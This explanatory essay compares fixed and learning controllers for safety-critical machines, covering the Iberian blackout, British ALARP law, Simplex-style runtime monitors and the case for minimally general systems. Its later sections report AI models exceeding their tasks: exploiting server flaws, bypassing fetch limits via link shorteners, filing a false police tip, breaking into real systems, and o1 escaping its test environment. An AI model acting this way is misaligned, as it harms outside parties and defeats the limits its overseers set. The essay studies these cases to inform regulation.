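Operators influence voltage with reactive power, a flow of energy that swings back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A power station that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. Two simple control rules differ in what determines the amount:

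fixed power factor: reactive power absorbed = r × output

voltage control: reactive power absorbed = k × (voltage − target)

Many Spanish wind and solar plants used the first rule. Suppose such a plant generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10 units, even if the voltage is already too high and the grid needs it to absorb more.

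*The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical analysis, reports that large renewable plants on fixed power factor cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the 48 seconds from 12:32 on 28 April 2025. As their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Protective equipment then began to disconnect plants to save them from overvoltage, and each disconnection removed more absorption. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing, gives the sequence.

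| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Automatic defences disconnected customers, as engineers had designed them to do, but this could not stop a collapse that excessive voltage had caused.

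Fixed settings therefore played a large part. Besides the power-factor rule, many plants had protection settings that broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, so voltage had little room to rise before plants began to disconnect.

Other causes had little to do with settings. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Operators connected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. Half an hour earlier, operators had also dealt with slow swings of power across Europe. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), they reduced exports to France and switched in 11 lines in Spain, which calmed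 the swings but worsened the overvoltage. The expert panel, however, describes the voltage at that stage as higher but still within the permitted range, and concludes that the blackout had no single root cause.

The plants on fixed power factor had no voltage feedback. An ordinary fixed controller can provide it, much as the tank controller responds to the water level. The panel says its recommended solutions are already technically feasible. Some obstacles were legal. Industry associations, which have an interest in the matter, said in Strategic Energy (2025) that the rules at the time did not allow renewable plants to take part in voltage control.

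None of this shows that a learning controller would have prevented the blackout. If engineers had trained one only to reduce the power swings, it could have learned to switch in the same 11 lines. A better fixed rule was available for both the blackout and the 737 MAX, so the harm comparison should be between an adaptive controller and the best fixed one that engineers could build. The harm done under the old rule may be a poor guide to how that fixed controller would perform.

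### The "reasonably practicable" test

British safety law requires owners to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", not to pick the controller with the lowest yearly harm. Engineers usually call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal set out the test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An owner may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

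Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

Keeping a fixed controller can be a safety measure of this kind. Its cost is the everyday saving that the owner gives up, and its benefit is the accident harm avoided. If d is the factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, the owner must keep the fixed controller unless:

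LF − LA > d × (pA − pF) × S

No law sets the value of d. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the current guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, cites figures that a former head of HSE suggested at a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. He proposed a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public, and about 10 for higher risks to the public.

With a factor of 2, the limit on pA for the tank in the field falls from 0.021 to 0.011. With a factor of 10, the limit for the tank above the hospital falls from 0.0012 to 0.00102, so the adaptive controller would have to be almost exactly as safe as the fixed one. ONR accepts these calculations as support for an argument, but not as the whole argument. The extra weight on safety makes sense here because the water company keeps the £2,000 while the patients bear most of the risk.

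The test needs more care when the everyday losses are themselves injuries. An owner can weigh the cost of electricity against safety, but poor control of blood sugar harms health. Multiplying only the accident side by 10 would then protect patients from rare accidents but allow daily damage to their health. HSE recognises in its guidance that a measure against one risk can increase another, and asks regulators to examine the trade-off.

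### How the test treats an unknown pA

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how HSE handles unknown probabilities. One of its rules is that a lack of evidence of risk does not count as evidence that there is no risk, so a learning controller gets little credit for running for a few months without trouble. HSE is now reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, but says it does not intend to change the principles of its framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

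The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a precautionary approach if two conditions hold. There must be good reason to think that serious harm could occur, based on evidence or a plausible account of how it might happen, and the uncertainty must be too great for an ordinary risk assessment. A home thermostat would normally fail the first condition. A learning controller for a hospital ward would probably meet both, since engineers can describe how it might get worse at handling levels it rarely encounters.

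HSE then replaces the missing probability with a credible bad scenario. The greater the uncertainty, the further HSE moves this scenario from the most likely worst case towards the worst possible case. Suppose the engineers know only that pA is between 0.0005 and 0.01.

| | Tank in a field | Tank above a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly accident harm if pA is 0.01 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Factor for gross disproportion | 2 | 10 |
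| Everyday saving needed to justify the adaptive controller | More than 1.8 | More than 900 |
| Actual everyday saving | 2 | 2 |

The company can install the adaptive controller in the field without learning more about pA, because the decision is the same across pA's whole range. Over the hospital, the company would need much better evidence or a very large saving. HSE's framework requires regulators to consider a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risks.

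The same test could also favour the adaptive controller. If later evidence showed that pA was 0.0005, half the fixed controller's rate, the adaptive controller would be the safer choice, and the owner would need a good reason not to adopt it.

Where a fixed controller is recognised good practice for a job, HSE expects an owner who wants to use something else to show that it controls the risk at least as well. This is sensible when the fixed controller has a long record, but it can also keep a poor controller in use. KNKT notes that MCAS met all certification requirements while relying on one sensor. ONR wants good practice reviewed regularly, and owners have to reconsider their own risks as knowledge changes.

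British regulators want owners to consider removing the hazard or making the design inherently safer before arguing about probabilities. If the water company fitted a wide overflow pipe that led to a drain, a flood above the ward might do no more harm than one in the field. In that case, S would fall from 10,000 to 100, and the limit on pA in the plain comparison would rise from 0.0012 to 0.021. Fitting the pipe would probably cost much less than gathering 2,500 tank-years of evidence.

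## Can a simple monitor make a learning controller acceptable?

An overflow pipe protects the hospital ward whichever controller runs the pump, so people can trust the pipe without understanding the controller. Software can sometimes do a similar job. A learning controller runs the machine, while a simple program monitors the machine and takes over before it reaches a state it can't recover from. If this works, a regulator can examine the simple program closely and worry less about the learning controller.

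### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, helped to name this arrangement "Simplex" in 1998 and argued for it in a 2001 paper. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting problem. A programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The computer runs the fast program but prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items, then checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

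A command to a pump or a brake has no such simple test of correctness. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A verified monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach if it obeyed.
3. If a simple, verified controller could still recover from that state, the machine obeys, even if the command looks odd.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over and steers the machine back to safety. The complex controller may get control back later.

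Engineers have to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that both run on time, and that the simple controller works despite any fault they have planned for. They don't have to verify anything inside the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these designs, points out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when the complex controller changes. A controller that changes every day could therefore keep the same approval.

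Foo's slides on the 2001 paper, titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the paper's main conclusion that reliability comes from the simple core and not from the number of differently built versions. This fits the experiment in which 27 separately written programs kept failing together. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal flight controller has a backup based on the 747's much older control laws. He writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup can stabilise.

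### When a braking vehicle must switch

A driverless shuttle approaches a stationary obstacle. A learned controller sets the speed, and the backup can only brake. The monitor must call on the backup while the distance left still exceeds:

v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the time from the sensor reading until the brakes take effect, and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the shuttle travels 10 metres before the brakes take effect and another 33.3 while braking, or 43.3 in all. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the learned controller can stay in control for almost three seconds before the monitor must brake. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 40 metres away, the shuttle hits it at 23 km/h.

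A monitor that waits for a broken limit acts too late. At 40 metres, the shuttle has touched nothing and broken no limit, but its brakes can no longer prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones for this reason. In their example, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall is still in an allowed state, but not a safe one.

The formula also assumes a constant speed during the reaction time, when the learned controller is still in charge. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for that half second, the shuttle needs 47 metres. Designers add a margin for such things, and the margin costs speed. Suppose the monitor's sensor can confirm that the next 60 metres are clear. The highest speed from which the shuttle can stop within a distance D is:

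v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

| What the monitor assumes | Highest speed | Time to travel 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road (6 m/s²), no margin | 86 km/h | 6 min 57 s |
| Dry road, 10 metres of margin | 78 km/h | 7 min 41 s |
| Wet road (3 m/s²), no margin | 63 km/h | 9 min 30 s |
| Wet road, 10 metres of margin | 57 km/h | 10 min 30 s |

The most cautious monitor makes the journey take 50% longer. Unless it can measure the road's grip, it does this on dry days too. An owner who chose the learned controller for its speed may lose that whole advantage to the safety margin.

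Other designs correct a command instead of replacing the controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a neural-network flight controller with a filter that does this. The filter passes any command that respects the limits on location and collision, and otherwise sends the closest safe command. A separate monitor can hand the aircraft to a human safety pilot.

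### Splitting the burden of proof

The monitor also changes how much testing a developer needs, because an accident now takes two failures:

accidents per hour = rescues needed per hour × share of rescues that fail

Suppose the monitor has to rescue the learned controller once in 1,000 hours, and one rescue in 10,000 fails. The accident rate is then 10⁻⁷ per hour. To show that directly, a developer would need 30 million hours without an accident. Testing the two rates separately takes about 3,000 hours without a rescue and 30,000 successful rescues on a test bench, which is realistic.

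The multiplication is valid only if the staged emergencies resemble real ones and whatever upsets the learned controller does not also upset the monitor. The result also depends on the learned controller continuing to perform reasonably well. If its learning goes wrong and it needs a rescue every hour, the accident rate rises a thousandfold even though the monitor hasn't changed. This could happen gradually. If training rewards speed and ignores rescues, it may push the controller towards the threshold where the monitor takes over, because the monitor prevents most of the consequences. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

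### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers call these arrangements runtime assurance. The American standards body ASTM explains how to build one in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote mainly for drones and first published in 2017. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the 2017 and 2021 editions were the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance.

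ASTM's design has an unverified "complex function", a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. An input manager checks the sensor data before the monitor uses them. Designers set two boundaries. The outer one marks where the system has failed, and the inner one triggers the switch. For the tank, these might be 2.5 and 2.4 metres.

Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the states in which some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it:

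coverage = states a monitor can judge ∩ states a recovery function can handle

If the tank's monitor can assess levels from 0.5 to 3 metres and the backup can handle levels up to 2.4 metres, the coverage is 0.5 to 2.4 metres. The standard allows the system to operate only within that range.

Another requirement covers the time from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and avoid using a monitor to excuse a badly designed complex function.

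In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the current edition, explain that the monitor and backup need the same assurance level the complex function would have needed. If a failure could be catastrophic, both need level A. Developers therefore need just as much rigour, but they can apply it to a small hand-written program, for which DO-178C works well.

One of the standard's non-binding examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A recovery function backs it up, and the pilot backs up both. An FAA software specialist contributed the example, which shows what an application might look like but is not an approval.

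### Auto GCAS

The best-documented system of this type in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors human pilots. It has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014 and contains no machine learning. It compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the manoeuvre starts at the last instant and that the pilot can override it.

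In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

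Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article on Israel's purchase of the system, gives the same figures as minimums. The US Navy will also install it on two types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground cause three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, and according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

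These figures come from the system's developers, and a count of saves leaves out needless and failed interventions. But an unconscious pilot is about as unreliable as a controller can get, and the fixed program recovered the aircraft without any model of why he had stopped flying. A neural network flying the aircraft might still need rescuing far more often than a trained pilot does. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that humans supervise the flights in the current American tests of F-16s that AI can fly.

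There is less evidence on monitors for systems with a learned component. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design based on the first edition of F3269. The project's website, Assured Autonomy, reports a demonstration on a Boeing system for automatic taxiing, in which the researchers simulated a defect in the learned component and the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't establish how often it would fail.

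### Checking for rails instead of obstacles

Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, a presentation for the International Union of Railways, proposes that the checker behind a railway obstacle detector look for clear track. This is meant to avoid the checker's apparent need for an obstacle detector of its own.

A trained network examines the image from one camera and marks the path of the track ahead. A safety controller with no trained parts then examines the image from another camera, but only along the lines the network marked. It checks that a rail is visible on each side, that the rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the curves and slopes are possible for a railway. If so, it calculates how far the free track extends. If not, it reports a distance of zero, and the train has to stop.

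After training on 650 images from a train simulation game, the network was right only about 90% of the time, so it could never perform a safety function alone. Here, if the controller works as intended, the network's mistakes cause delays instead of collisions. *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), by CLEARSY, which carried out the study, concludes that safety rests entirely on the controller.

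That conclusion depends on Henon's premise that only a free track can look like two parallel lines at the right spacing. The premise is doubtful, because a person lying between the rails or a branch hanging above them could leave both rails visible. The controller might also validate the wrong track where several run side by side, which Henon mentions but does not address. The project was a proof of concept that measured distance inaccurately, and Henon does not present it as a product.

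The method may still be useful elsewhere. Henon recommends it for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, which is also why Sha's sorting example works. Finding the track in an image is hard, but a monitor can check the spacing of two lines with simple geometry.

### International guidance

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers this approach for industry in general. It deals with AI inside safety functions and with safety functions that contain no AI but protect equipment that AI controls. It discusses ways to detect trouble and switch away from the AI, and supervisors that keep a system within safe limits. It also warns that continuously improving a model undermines its verification, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. This is a strong reason to keep learning out of the monitor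 and a weaker one to keep it out of the controller being monitored.

TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is still in development and will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, its scope again includes conventional safety functions around AI. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and comments on a committee draft of the examples part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026.

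### Where a monitor fails

Simplex needs a safe state that the backup can reach and stay in. The shuttle can stop, although a sudden stop on a motorway may cause a crash behind it. An insulin pump can't simply switch off, and an aircraft has to keep flying. Physical damage adds to the problem. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so a backup designed for the healthy system may no longer work. They propose a more robust design, but the difficulty affects the most attractive use of learning in flight, which is controlling a damaged aircraft. If the backup can't fly an aircraft with a jammed tail surface, the failure that NASA simulated on its F-15, the monitor has nothing safe to switch to, and a regulator can rely only on the evidence for the network itself.

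A monitor can also miss a fault if it relies on the same sensor as the controller. If the tank's only level sensor sticks at 1.9 metres, the learned controller keeps pumping and the monitor doesn't detect a problem. The float switch works because it doesn't use that sensor. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS could push the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and false readings contributed to two fatal crashes.

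Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on a design for self-driving cars that checks learned perception with a conventional program reading lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 metres, the program is certain to detect a 70-centimetre obstacle from 60 metres, but a 40-centimetre obstacle only from 30 metres. To protect against the smaller obstacle, the designers would have to lower the shuttle's top speed on a dry road from 86 to 58 km/h.

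The earlier design could only order a full stop, and its caution slowed the car even when the learned perception was working. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the learned layer propose a new action within the safe limits before the safety layer overrides it. They also let the safety layer use lane positions from the learned layer, which safety standards normally prohibit. They prove that this preserves the guarantee under stated conditions, including that the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. But the two may read the same sensors, and low sun could cause errors in both at once. A regulator should want evidence about such shared causes of error before accepting this exception to the standards.

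Sometimes nobody can work out which states are recoverable. The shuttle's recoverable states depend on a speed and a distance, but a power grid's depend on thousands of changing quantities. Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, the voltage was within its permitted range, but operators could not tell from this how large a disturbance the grid could survive. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. Computing recoverable states in advance makes them quick to look up but gives overcautious results, while computing them during operation sacrifices less performance but can overload a small computer. The researchers combined the two methods and kept their system safe in simulation, but they had to add margins on physical equipment because their model had left out some of its dynamics.

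If the shuttle's monitor is set for a dry road and the road is wet, the backup brakes at 43.3 metres as designed, but the shuttle still hits the obstacle at 51 km/h.

Designers of controllers that use large general-purpose models may want the monitor to act when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that places Simplex around such models, notes that thresholds set by testing do not provide formal guarantees. A confidence threshold is harder to defend than a limit on a physical quantity such as water level or distance.

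Finally, the backup may no longer work. ASTM requires a recovery function to be available when the monitor selects it, but if the learned controller performs well, the backup may sit idle for years while a valve seizes and the operators who knew the manual procedure retire. Cyber-security agencies already advise plant owners to keep a fallback without AI. Owners could also run the plant on it regularly. If the water company used the fixed controller for one day a month, it would lose about £66 of its £2,000 yearly saving. Staff would get practice, and the company would find faults and learn how much the learned controller actually saves.

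### A fixed layer with learning above it

A regulator could prohibit learned components in the monitor, the switch and the backup, while allowing the main controller to learn. The tank example shows what such a rule might contain.

| Requirement | At the water tank |
|---|---|
| No trained part in the safety layer | Engineers write the level check, the switch and the two-gain equation |
| Separate sensing | The monitor reads a pressure gauge at the base, not the controller's level sensor |
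| Operation only within coverage | The fixed controller takes over if the gauge fails |
| A limit on rescues | After more than one in 1,000 hours, learning stops until the developers find the cause |
| Regular use of the backup | The fixed controller runs one day a month |

Under this rule, the regulator would approve only the safety layer and its limits, so the learning controller's weights could change every minute without a new application. The regulator would still need a record of the safety layer's interventions, because a rising rate may be the only outward sign that learning has gone wrong.

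The safety layer limits the probability of a serious accident but does little to prevent everyday harm. An insulin controller that slowly learned to keep glucose somewhat too high would never trigger the cut-off for low glucose, so its maker would have to monitor average results as well.

The rule is most restrictive where nobody can build the fixed layer. No simple check yet exists for a camera that has to recognise a person lying between the rails, so the regulator must either judge the trained model on evidence about the model itself or keep a driver on the train.

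## Should the law prefer the least general system that can do the job?

Rules against learned parts or learning in service restrict where a controller's behaviour comes from and whether it changes, but not how much the controller can do. A water company could connect a large language model to a tank's pump, freeze the model's parameters, instructions and memory, and comply with any rule against learning in service. The same frozen model could also write letters to customers or a program that attacks the company's network. Some engineers and AI researchers consider this extra ability a hazard in itself and think the law should discourage it.

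### Learning and generality

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do without being rebuilt. A system can be general without learning in service, and vice versa.

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A small network that turns the water level into a flow | A language model with frozen parameters |
| Learns in service | The same small network, still training on the tank's data | A language model that keeps updating its weights |

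Freezing a narrow system makes it much easier to test. If the small network reads only the water level, to the nearest millimetre between 0 and 3 metres, it has 3,001 possible inputs, and a test bench could try them all in seconds. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Freezing the model guarantees that it will treat a given prompt the same way tomorrow as it does today, but developers will have tried almost none of the possible prompts.

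Suppose somebody writes "drain before Monday's inspection" in the maintenance log, meaning a different tank. The note can't affect the two-gain equation, because the log isn't one of its inputs. A language model that receives the log along with the water level may empty the tank it controls, even though the model hasn't changed since approval.

A minimum-capability rule would allow a system no more learning or generality than its task needs. Unlike a minimum performance standard, it would limit what the system can do besides its job.

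### The case for less capability

Chemical engineers have made this kind of argument since the 1970s. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped. The usual response to such accidents was to add alarms, valves and procedures. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemicals company ICI, wanted engineers to ask first why a plant held so much dangerous material. His 1978 article *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak* helped to found inherently safer design, in which engineers use less of a dangerous substance, replace it, handle it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. Removing a dangerous substance also removes the risk that the equipment protecting people from it will fail. Similarly, a machine that fills a tank doesn't need the ability to attack computer networks, so its owner could avoid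 that hazard by choosing a controller without it.

A known difficulty with Kletz's approach is that removing one hazard can add another. A plant with smaller storage tanks needs more deliveries, and each delivery risks a spill. Similarly, an owner who replaces one general model with six narrow ones has to design and test the connections between them.

Computer security has a similar principle, called least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) says that every program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A payroll program without access to medical records can't leak them, even if it is badly written. Least privilege limits what a system can access, whereas a minimum-capability rule limits what it is able to do. At the tank, the owner could apply least privilege to a language model by giving it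 a single output wire that carries only a flow setting between 0 and 1.5 cubic metres a minute. The model could still write an attack program, though it would have nowhere to send it, and it could still set the wrong flow.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for simple models in decisions about people. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that can draw on more than 130 items of information and that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Rudin and her colleagues found that three rules, using only age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests about as accurately. She argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of a few meaningful quantities. If many different models fit the data about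 equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read.

A tank's sensors supply that kind of data, but a camera does not, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her evidence is therefore strongest for the controllers that already have good fixed versions.

Researchers who worry about very powerful AI argue for tools over agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern that opposes this position, quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that developers could provide even very advanced abilities through many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of one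 general agent.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. According to the essay's website, nobody should build systems with all three until developers can guarantee that the systems are secure. The chapter *Engineering the future* recommends many other forms of AI, provided that AI "remains a human tool".

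Aguirre's version of the argument for tools suits controllers better than Karnofsky's. Every automatic controller carries out what it calculates, so even the two-gain equation is an agent in Karnofsky's sense. It has complete autonomy over the pump, but no generality and very little intelligence. Requiring a person to approve each change of flow would only make it worse. For a regulator of controllers, the argument is therefore a reason to keep autonomous systems narrow.

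### General agents outside their tasks

Until recently, the claim that a general system might do something quite different from its job rested mainly on theory and laboratory tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of this on real websites, some run by American government agencies. During tests and internal work, Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that a website had restricted to users who had an access token or paid a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

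*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) describes a case from 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in the form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given.

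The real-world effects were minimal, and the murder tip came from a very loose instruction, whereas a pump controller's instructions would be much tighter. The link-shortening case bears more directly on control, because Anthropic had limited what the model could fetch and the model bypassed the limit using software that was never meant to allow it. An owner who relies on least privilege needs limits that the model can't bypass, such as the single wire.

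More serious cases came from cyber-security tests, in which developers ask a model to break into a simulated system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the safeguards of the general-release models switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

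Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems after a configuration error connected a test to the internet. How often this happens depends heavily on which runs one counts.

| Runs counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK tests with internet access and safeguards off | 9 in 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Cyber-security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access | 3 in about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
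| A very wide range of tests and training runs | 4 in about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

We can learn little from the bottom row about a model with internet access, since most of those runs showed no sign of a connection, or from the top row about a model that nobody has asked to hack anything. No row gives a failure rate for a language model that runs a pump. But Claude's testers had mistakenly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. A narrow network would have been harmless in the same situation because it could not have used the connection.

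*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, cites similar behavior in an OpenAI model, o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. The page argues that developers can't make a general model docile just by wanting it to be, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. If this is right, regulators should give little weight to a supplier's description of its product as "a tool".

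### Objections and replies

Economists and lawyers often say that the law should specify results and let engineers choose how to achieve them. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, directs American agencies to set performance objectives, where feasible, instead of prescribing how to comply. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade calls on governments to base product rules on performance instead of design "wherever appropriate". On this view, the water company must keep the hospital ward dry, and the regulator should not consider whether an equation or a language model controls the pump.

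A performance objective is difficult to apply because somebody has to measure the performance before the flood. When no test can show that a system meets its target, as with 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the regulator has to judge the design, and a simple design is easier to judge. Both legal texts allow this, since a performance objective that nobody can check is hardly feasible.

Narrow systems may also handle unusual cases badly. In 2021 Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a network trained only on a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both correctly classified 76% of ordinary photographs from that collection. On household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP was right 72% of the time and the narrower network 33%. On sketches, the figures were 60% and 25%. A regulator who had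 insisted on the narrower network would have given up no accuracy in ordinary tests but a great deal in the strange conditions where accidents happen.

CLIP also read handwritten digits correctly only 88% of the time, worse than one of the simplest statistical methods. Newer general models are much better, so they probably no longer have this weakness, but the comparison shows that breadth helps with some jobs and does not help with others.

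This objection should most change how legislators write the rule. They have to define "the job" to include rare cases, so that a supplier of railway obstacle detectors may use a broadly trained model if narrower ones overlook people in fog. CLIP is also broad only in what it recognises, since it produces scores and can't open a web page. A rule could therefore allow a model to recognise almost anything while restricting its output to "obstacle" or "no obstacle".

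A preference for simple systems could protect the companies that already sell them. Suppose two firms supply most tank controllers and have engineers on the committee that writes the standard. They can say for decades that their product is adequate, and a newcomer must first prove them wrong. But the least general system need not be the oldest. The same preference would favor a new company selling a small frozen network over an established one selling a general AI platform. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable general models, so an industry that depended on those models would also have powerful suppliers. The remedy in both cases is to compare how well the products do the job and to repeat the comparison every few years.

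Preferring the least general system has drawbacks even when the comparison is fair. If a less capable system's everyday losses injure people, as with insulin, the harm comparison can favour the more capable system, and a rule that counts only accidents would leave those injuries out. A general model may also bring benefits that nobody specified, such as connecting an operator's note about a noisy bearing with a slight fall in flow. A strict rule would give no credit for this, because nobody would list it as part of the pump's job. An owner could get most of this benefit from a general model that reads the records and writes to the operator but has no connection to the pump.

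### Will simple systems lose anyway?

Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents whatever their merits, partly because people are slow. If a person's checks take half the time of each decision, then even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / share of the time that the person takes

People may also stop improving the results. In chess contests between teams that paired humans with computers, human judgement once helped, but from about 2007 human mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that agents can become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from and how much computation to spend on a problem.

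The argument about speed is much weaker for controllers. A narrow controller running the two-gain equation doesn't have to wait for a person either, so it can be as fast as a general one. The argument about intelligence applies only where more intelligence would improve the result, and holding water at 2 metres leaves little room for improvement.

Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent never does worse than a tool, since it can always choose not to act. The proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to stop, but in the cases Anthropic calls persistence, the models did not stop.

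Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt them will remain. The essay is therefore a stronger argument against voluntary advice than against law. If competitors save money by handing more control to general agents, an owner who prefers a simple system will find it hard to keep unless the law binds the competitors too. CISA and its partners advise considering established tools first, but their advice is not binding.

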